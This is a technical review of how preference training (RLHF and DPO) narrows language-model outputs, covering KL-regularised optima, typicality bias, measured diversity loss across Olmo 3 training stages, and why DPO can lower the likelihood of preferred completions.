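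Setting β to 1 does not make the model's outputs match raters' preferences, because the reference model's probabilities still affect the result. If the reference model gives the majority's answer only 10% of the time and 80% of raters prefer it, the optimal model at β = 1 gives it 31% of the time, which under-represents the majority. At β = 0.1 the figure rises to 99.999%, which all but eliminates the minority's answer. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences of the same general type does not remove the bias. Stopping training early does not fully remove it either, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

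They then replaced the KL penalty with an entropy-based one and measured how far two trained models were from their reward models' preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This suggests that the objective contributes to the mismatch, although the new objective comes close to minimising the quantity they measured. The remaining divergence shows that changing the objective was not enough to match the preferences in practice.

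Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both blame the KL penalty for this concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces it to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The 51/49 case supports this. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the slightly preferred answer every time, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.1 gives it 60% of the time. The penalty therefore reduces the concentration, but at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve the raters' proportions. It also carries over the reference model's biases.

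With KL regularisation, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the regularisation prevents mode collapse, but it offers little protection in practice. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million, so a user would almost never see it.

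Whether this concentration is harmful depends on why the raters disagree. If 80% of them pick the correct answer to a factual question, always giving that answer is better than matching their proportions and being wrong 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that when disagreement is mostly random error, favouring the majority filters out the noise, as a vote would. They cite a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used in some of their experiments, and much of that disagreement may be noise. Matching raters' proportions makes more sense for questions of taste or politics, where the minority has not made a mistake.

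### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

A common explanation for the loss of variety concerns the direction of the KL divergence. If p is a target distribution and q is the model, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence averages over the target's answers, and the reverse divergence over the model's. Suppose the target gives answers A and B half the time each, while the model gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is 0.64. If the model never gives B, the forward divergence becomes infinite, but the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69.

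Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Minimising the forward divergence places the curve between the peaks, where the target may have little probability, while minimising the reverse divergence places it on one peak and misses the other.

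*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence from the distribution of its example answers. It therefore strongly penalises a model for dropping a kind of answer that appears in the data. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence to the target distribution π*. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why reinforcement learning reduces diversity, because the model settles on some of the target's likely regions and neglects others.

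GX-Chen and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. A single bell curve can fit only one of two separate peaks, but a language model can represent many. If the model can match the target exactly, both divergences are zero when it does, so the shape of the target determines how varied the outputs are. They argue that the usual target is itself narrow. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the target makes the better of two answers about 10^43 times as likely as the other, even if both are equally likely under the reference model.

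Nor does a forward KL penalty guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that putting KL(π_ref‖π) in the objective leads to a different optimum:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the two answers in the previous example are the only ones possible, this optimum gives the better one 99.5% and the other 0.5%. That is still very concentrated, though far less extreme than with the reverse penalty.

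The two explanations are compatible. The target is the distribution that perfect training would produce, and the direction of the divergence can affect what a model learns when it falls short of that target. The reverse divergence is an average over the model's own outputs, so training that estimates it from samples gets no direct signal about a good answer that the model never produces.

### Ties, near-ties and synonyms

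When two answers have the same reward, the reward term in the log-ratio formula is zero, so the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio between them for any β. This matters in mathematics and coding, where a correct answer often earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a reference model gives a common correct solution 10% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. With a very small β, the optimal model gives the common solution 99% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues prove that standard DPO also preserves this ratio.

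GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that standard, a model can fail even if its correct answers become no less varied. In the example, training removed the wrong answers but left the 100-to-1 imbalance unchanged.

Slocum and colleagues use synonyms to show how the objective can remove harmless variety. A person with no strong preference between two synonyms will choose each about half the time, yet they argue that the optimal model would use one of them almost always. If the reference model uses both words equally, β alone can't cause this when the tie is exact, but at β = 0.01 a 51/49 preference is enough to make one word appear 98% of the time.

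An error in the reward model has the same effect as a real preference. If the reward model happens to score one of two synonyms 0.05 higher, the optimal policy uses that word 62% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.01. DPO has a related problem when a dataset contains only one judgement per pair, because an indifferent rater's arbitrary choice then counts as a unanimous preference.

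### Raters' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters also break ties in a consistent direction. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional text even when it is no better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\epsilon$$

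Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

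Without the noise term, this reward leads to the optimum

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta\big),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Equally useful answers differ in probability only through the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^\gamma$. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, training makes likely answers even more likely, much as a low sampling temperature does. Better reward modelling would not help, because the bias is in the data and the reward model would reproduce it.

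The size of the effect is less certain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split between two equally useful answers into 94/6. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole completion. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α for the whole completion is 0.0057, so γ is only 1.06 and the 60/40 split becomes 61/39. The bias grows with the difference in log-probability between the answers, and at a difference of 20 the same γ roughly triples the odds in favour of the more typical one.

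Typicality is also hard to separate from quality. Text to which a base model assigns high probability may be clearer or more fluent, and raters may have good reason to prefer it. Matching the pairs on correctness does not rule this out.

### Narrower than what?

An objective can amplify majorities without making a model less varied than people are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that whether the optimum is narrower than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the human responses chosen as the target. They measure concentration by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

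$$C(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)^2$$

Suppose 95% of people answer a question with A and the rest answer B, so two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.905. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and 55% of raters prefer A, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives A 88% of the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.79, so its answers vary more than people's do.

Preference training can also increase variety. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B otherwise, but 55% of raters prefer B, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 55% A and 45% B. Narrowing is more likely when raters prefer what the reference model already tends to produce, and typicality bias makes them more likely to do so.

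Skobelev and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show how often preference training has either effect. They do show that instruction-tuned models are not always too uniform. On surveys, three of the four models initially matched their own answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people matched one another's, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, two of the four wrote more varied solutions than people did.

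### Stopping short of the optimum

All these results describe the end point of perfect training, which a real run may never reach. For a trained model $\hat\pi$ and a human target p, Skobelev and colleagues split the difference in concentration into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(p)=\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)]-C(\pi^*)\big)+\big(C(\pi^*)-C(p)\big)$$

The first bracket is the gap between the trained model and the optimum, which arises from limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. The second comes from the objective and would remain even with unlimited data.

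A short run can leave a model more varied than the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealised learning, the log-probability ratio between two outcomes changes linearly. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After T steps without a KL penalty, the probability of answer y is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(ηT r(y)), which is the KL-regularised optimum for β = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01 and a 55/45 split among raters, a model that starts with both answers equally likely would give the majority's answer 55% of the time at step 100 and 88% at step 1,000.

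Training can also leave a model's outputs less varied than the optimum, because the objective barely penalises the loss of a good alternative. If π* assigns probability 1/2 to each of two answers and the model always gives one of them, J falls short of its maximum by β log 2. That is 0.07 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.01. Noise in the reward estimates could easily hide a difference this small.

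DPO runs can also end far from the optimum. The run that Chen and colleagues followed left most of the wrongly ordered pairs uncorrected. When each pair has only one preference judgement, the optimum is at an infinite log-ratio, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model moves towards it. Because the model uses the same parameters for every completion, an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of texts outside the dataset, in ways that the formula for π* cannot predict.

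## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Real training runs stop at different distances from the optimum, so the loss of variety has to be measured, and the result depends on the baseline. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF models with the SFT models they started from, a comparison that can't detect variety lost during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues compared every stage with the base model, which had no post-training, and found that SFT can cause most of the loss.

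### From SFT to RLHF

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT, about 64,000 comparisons for the reward model, and a KL coefficient of 0.05 for reinforcement learning. Each model then generated 16 summaries per post.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording (EAD) and in meaning (embedding distance). Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but the difference was much smaller. NLI diversity showed no meaningful difference in either comparison. Kirk and colleagues computed it on individual sentences drawn from the summaries. Two such sentences can be unrelated even when the full summaries have the same meaning, so the measure may have missed some repetition.

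The same experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models, showed extreme losses of per-input diversity. In the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, EAD fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and embedding distance from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen copies of one summary with no internal repetition would have an EAD of about 0.06, so the model was giving almost the same summary every time for a given post. NLI diversity also fell sharply, unlike in LLaMA. Yet the model's cross-input scores were the same as the SFT model's, at 0.87 for EAD and 0.73 for embedding distance, so its summaries still differed from post to post.

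The reward model alone might cause some of this narrowing, because it could favour one style of summary. Kirk and colleagues tested this with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. With LLaMA, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. Selection by the reward model therefore does not fully explain the small loss of cross-input diversity under RLHF. The OPT results are less clear, because best-of-64 sampling lowered the embedding distance between summaries of different posts from 0.73 to 0.71 in the largest model.

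Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with KL penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and per-input diversity fell as the coefficient rose. The summaries generally got worse as well. Going by the formula for the optimum, diversity should have risen, because a larger coefficient should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. These runs probably ended some way from the optimum, but it is unclear why diversity fell.

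All this evidence of loss comes from summarisation, since the study's instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could study each training stage separately because Olmo 3's developers released the training data and the models saved during training. They examined 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model.

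The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. It goes through the same kinds of stages, but its SFT data come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

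Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each model for every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and programming to stories and contested questions. They used a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before measuring diversity. The table shows the average change in per-input embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
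|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models ended up with about a third of the base model's semantic diversity, but they lost the rest at different stages. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The average Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers in a set of 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. These figures slightly understate the losses because the study didn't use the base model's recommended sampling settings, which would have made its answers about 14% more varied by embedding distance.

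The loss of diversity varies widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles, the final Think model kept 20% of the base model's diversity. It kept 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations that include contested topics, and 62% on geometry problems. Unusually, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO restored diversity in the Instruct line equal to 21% of the base model's score, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

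Reinforcement learning reduced variety only a little in the RL-Zero models, but it also did little to improve most answers. These models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. It is therefore hard to tell whether this kind of training preserves variety or barely changes the model.

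### The role of the training data

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early loss in the Think line to its narrow SFT data. Answers from two teacher models with similar origins probably cover only a small part of the possible range.

The Instruct line offers some support, because its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. Average diversity had already dropped to 38% of the base level by then, and training on broader data raised it to 62%, so further fine-tuning can evidently restore variety. However, on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formatting rules, the Instruct model was less varied after SFT than the Think model.

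The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data include examples of software function calls and leave out the reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so they say that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data.

Skobelev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the data matter. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three opinion surveys, varying the size of the training set. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical rate at which a model's answers matched one another was within 10% of the human rate for all four models. Very small training sets could reduce variety. One model began with almost exactly the human level of variety on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. After fine-tuning on a small sample, its answers matched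 one another 2.2 times as often as people's did, and more data then brought it back to the human level.

The preference data may also affect how much variety DPO removes. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and by only 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little diversity left to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Instruct also lost a larger share of the diversity it had when DPO began (37%, compared with about 11% for Think). The two lines also used different preference data, with the Instruct set adding multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that when a model's answers are already concentrated, the preferred and dispreferred completions are both close to what it usually writes, so DPO has less effect on it.

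### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give uniform answers because every line of reasoning leads to the same answer. They inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer immediately, and concluded that this did not restore diversity on any task.

Their scores support that conclusion for the 12 tasks other than summarisation. On those tasks, the final Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the Reddit summarisation task TL;DR, which Kirk and colleagues also used, the distance instead doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose on two other summarisation tasks, from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail news articles and from 0.09 to 0.17 on XSum.

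Quality also fell without reasoning, with the model's win rate against reference summaries dropping from 38% to 13% on TL;DR, from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail and from 96% to 74% on XSum. Some of the added variety may therefore come from bad summaries. On most tasks, though, the narrowing persists when the model answers directly, so it seems to come from the trained weights rather than the reasoning format.

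### More varied wording, less varied meaning

All the Olmo 3 losses described so far are losses in diversity of meaning. Average EAD instead rose from 0.42 in the base model to about 0.58 in both final models. The table compares the two measures on six tasks.

| Task | EAD: base | EAD: Think | EAD: Instruct | Embedding distance: base | Embedding distance: Think | Embedding distance: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
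| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

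The diversity measures differ most on stories. After post-training, n-gram diversity more than tripled, while embedding distance fell by almost two-thirds. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different stories in a set of 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording for much the same content.

The base model's very low EAD may partly reflect repetition within individual stories. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 outputs, so a passage that recurs within one story lowers the score just as a passage shared between stories does. Base models are prone to looping, especially at low temperatures, and the study let them write up to 32,768 tokens. If the base model's stories contained loops, part of the rise in EAD would come from post-training stopping them, not from greater variety between stories.

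Karouzos and colleagues do not report how repetitive the base model's text was, but two of their results are relevant. At the recommended sampling settings, the base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23, so the choice of settings explains about a fifth of the gap to Think's 0.80. The base model also scored lowest on the four tasks whose answers, averaged over all the models, were longest. Repetitive loops would produce that pattern, but so would any length penalty that EAD fails to remove. The fall in semantic diversity doesn't depend on this issue because it shows up in a different measure.

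Shypula and colleagues found the same split when they used 100 story prompts to compare versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with different post-training. Preference-tuned models scored 1.48 standard deviations higher than SFT models on EAD and 2.39 lower on conceptual and thematic differences as judged by GPT-4.1 mini (both figures are Cohen's d).

Variety in wording and variety in meaning sometimes fall together. On programming tasks, preference tuning lowered the n-gram score in the Llama models, and in OPT both measures collapsed under RLHF. In Olmo 3, EAD fell for both final models on five of the 15 tasks: XSum, GSM8K, algebra and two sets of programming problems. Because wording and meaning diverge in other cases, a high n-gram score is weak evidence of varied content, particularly in long, open-ended writing.

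On stories, NLI diversity fell only from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct, so the stories still made different claims. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04, which means that its answers contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. The score alone is not enough to tell whether this reflects a range of viewpoints or plain inconsistency.

### Losing errors and losing alternatives

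Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. A base model that solves half of a set of problems produces many different incorrect answers, and removing them makes its outputs more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) for the view that diversity collapse is this kind of quality control.

To test how much of the lost variety came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone. If post-training had only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same. The table compares the base model with the final Think model. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

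| Task | All answers: base | All answers: Think | Correct answers: base | Correct answers: Think | Fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.333 | 0.187 | 95% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 70% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.119 | 0.059 | 71% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 0.091 | 71% |
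| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.064 | 65% |

In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares than these scores imply: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP. The discrepancy matters most for MBPP, where most of the loss comes from the removal of errors by their figure, but from narrowing among correct programs by the scores. Another measure in the study, which compares the structure of correct MBPP programs, also fell, from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

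HumanEval, the other set of programming problems, is the best case for the quality-control view. Karouzos and colleagues put the share of narrowing there below 10%. However, by the study's main scoring, the base model solved only 14% of these problems even once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs comes from a small and probably easy selection of problems.

A milder form of this problem affects every row of the table. A prompt counts towards the correct-answer score only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the weaker base model is measured on fewer prompts than Think. Even so, the loss of variety among correct answers is large enough to show that post-training removed good alternatives as well as errors. This loss matters in practice because sampling many answers and taking a vote helps little when the answers are nearly identical.

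Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so their lost variety can't be split in the same way. A language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. This shows a large gain in quality, but not how many of the lost stories were worth keeping.

### More usable outputs, with more duplicates

Removing errors can also increase the number of different usable answers. Shypula and colleagues tested this with 108 programming prompts that described a program's input but left its purpose open. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt and was scored on effective semantic diversity, which counts only valid programs that behave differently.

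On this measure, preference-tuned models beat SFT models by 0.77 standard deviations. Most of the advantage came from models trained with reinforcement learning, which led by 2.49. DPO's lead of 0.39 could be due to chance.

The result changes when only valid programs are compared. Preference-tuned models then scored 1.31 standard deviations lower on diversity than SFT models, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.12 lower. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, and nine of them behave differently from one another. A preference-tuned model might write 20 valid programs out of 32, with 14 different behaviours. Its effective diversity is higher, at 14/32 (0.44) against 9/32 (0.28), even though a larger share of its valid programs are duplicates.

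This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, in which correct answers also became more alike, though the two studies address different questions. With only 32 samples, the preference-tuned model produces more distinct, working programs than the SFT model. The SFT model's valid programs repeat less often, so it might do better for someone who can sample thousands and discard the failures. Shypula and colleagues leave open how the comparison changes with larger samples.

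Their evidence on stories depends more on the weight given to quality in the score. For each pair of stories, they multiply the two quality ratings by the difference in content, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Two stories rated 0.9 that differ by 0.3 score 0.24, while two rated 0.4 that differ by 0.7 score 0.11. Preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations higher than SFT models because their better quality ratings more than made up for the smaller differences in content between their stories. A formula that gave quality less weight could have reversed the result.

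### Models that vary more than people do

A base model may be a poor standard for measuring lost variety if its outputs are more varied than anyone wants. Skobelev and colleagues used human answers as the standard, and call a model over-dispersed when its outputs resemble one another less than people's answers do.

Skobelev and colleagues' evidence for over-dispersion comes from programming. Four instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote 32 programs for each of up to 2,647 problems. The researchers converted each program into a tree representing its structure and measured similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. They divided the average similarity between a model's programs by the average similarity between human solutions, so a ratio below 1 means the model's programs were more varied. Before any further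 fine-tuning, the models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it.

Two problems weaken the Qwen result as evidence of useful variety. First, the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Wrong programs can differ in many ways, so errors may account for some of the extra variety, as they did for the Olmo 3 base model. Second, coverage was uneven, and one of the four models had a usable starting score on only 986 problems.

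A model could lose much of its original variety in post-training and still write more varied programs than people do. Skobelev and colleagues did not measure the models before instruction tuning, so the over-dispersion they found does not rule out such a loss. The surveys showed no clear over-dispersion. Three models were too uniform on them, and these fell furthest short of human variety on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys to cover many countries.

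## Why preferred answers become less likely during training

Likelihood displacement, in which preferred completions become less likely while the preference loss improves, has more than one cause.

### One loss, several outcomes

DPO permits displacement because its loss depends only on Δ, the change in the log-probability gap. Suppose β is 0.1 and both completions start with a log-probability of −50. Δ is zero at first, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then lowers the preferred completion to −60 and the dispreferred one to −80. The first has fallen by 10 and the second by 30, so Δ is 20 and the loss is

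$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times20)=\log(1+e^{-2})\approx0.127$$

The loss has dropped by more than four-fifths, yet the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred completion. The loss would be the same if the preferred completion's log-probability had stayed at −50 and the other's had fallen to −70, or if both had risen, to −25 and −45.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, distinguish these three ways of widening the gap and argue that training should lower the probability of the dispreferred completion without lowering that of the preferred one. Accuracy measures based on the gap don't distinguish the three either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses how often DPO shifts the ratio of the two probabilities in the right direction, and notes that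 both probabilities may fall even when the ratio shifts correctly.

Real training runs also show that the gap between preferred and rejected completions can widen whether the preferred completions become more or less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences. IPO and a modified version of DPO both widened the gap by 8.48 log units. IPO lowered the log-probability of preferred completions by 0.95 and that of unrelated responses by 7.82. The modified DPO raised the log-probability of preferred completions by 1.17 and lowered that of unrelated responses by 1.42. Standard DPO produced a wider gap, 14.45, but lowered the log-probability of preferred completions by 11.90.

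### How one completion pulls down the other

The form of the loss explains why the preferred completion can fall, but not why it does. The reason is that training raises one completion and lowers the other by adjusting the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. For very small steps on a single pair, DPO changes the log-probabilities at the rates

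$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=c\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=c\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $c=\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the weight that DPO gives to both completions. In the first equation, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of raising the preferred completion, and $g_w\cdot g_l$ is the side effect of lowering the dispreferred one. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so this side effect is usually a downward pull.

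Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6, so the log-likelihood of the preferred completion changes at a rate of −0.6c and that of the dispreferred one at −2.4c. Both fall, while the gap between them widens. If the cosine were 0.3, the log-likelihood of the preferred completion would rise instead.

However similar the two gradients are, these equations allow the preferred completion's likelihood to fall only if the dispreferred completion's gradient is longer. That is more likely when the dispreferred completion has more tokens, or when the model assigns its tokens low probability, since a token predicted with near certainty contributes almost no gradient.

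The equations also show what would prevent the fall. In the first example, the preferred completion's likelihood holds steady or rises, while the other's falls, if the preferred completion has between 1.6 and 2.5 times the weight of the other. DPO fixes that ratio at 1. When Chen, Wu and colleagues rescaled the two gradients during training to bring the ratio into this range, more runs preserved the likelihood of the preferred completions, which supports their account. They present the equations as a guide to the direction of change, not to a run's exact path.

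### Where the probability goes

When the preferred completion loses probability, other completions must gain it. Razin and colleagues studied which ones gain it in the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token completions.

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding, and the dot product of the two lists gives the token's logit, or raw score. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. To favour token $y_w$ over $y_l$, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the difference between their unembeddings. Logits increase most for tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction.

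Training on a pair of answers can raise the probability of an answer outside the pair. For example, each unembedding could be a single number for how strongly the word expresses agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", one such step changes them to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but only "Yes" gains probability. The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which contain many numbers, because whatever "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

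Razin and colleagues tested three models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
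|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

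Likelihood displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03 for Llama-3-8B, was benign because the notable gains went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. In the three cases where the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, some probability went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

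Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, answers with many tokens, or the preceding SFT stage. None of these factors is necessary, although some can make the fall in likelihood worse. In these experiments, displacement occurred with a single training example and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues also saw it in models without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

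### Scoring the similarity of a pair

For longer completions, the hidden embeddings matter too, because the model computes a new one at every token. Razin and colleagues combined them into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{w,k},\;\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{l,k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{w,k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred completion, and $h_{l,k}$ is the same for the dispreferred one. The score is the dot product of the two completions' summed embeddings, minus the dot product of the preferred sum with itself. If the preferred sum is (3, 1), a dispreferred sum of (4, 2) gives a score of 14 − 10 = 4, and a dispreferred sum of (1, 2) gives 5 − 10 = −5. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred completion's likelihood.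 The formula has the same structure as the condition on gradients above, with summed embeddings in place of $g_w$ and $g_l$.

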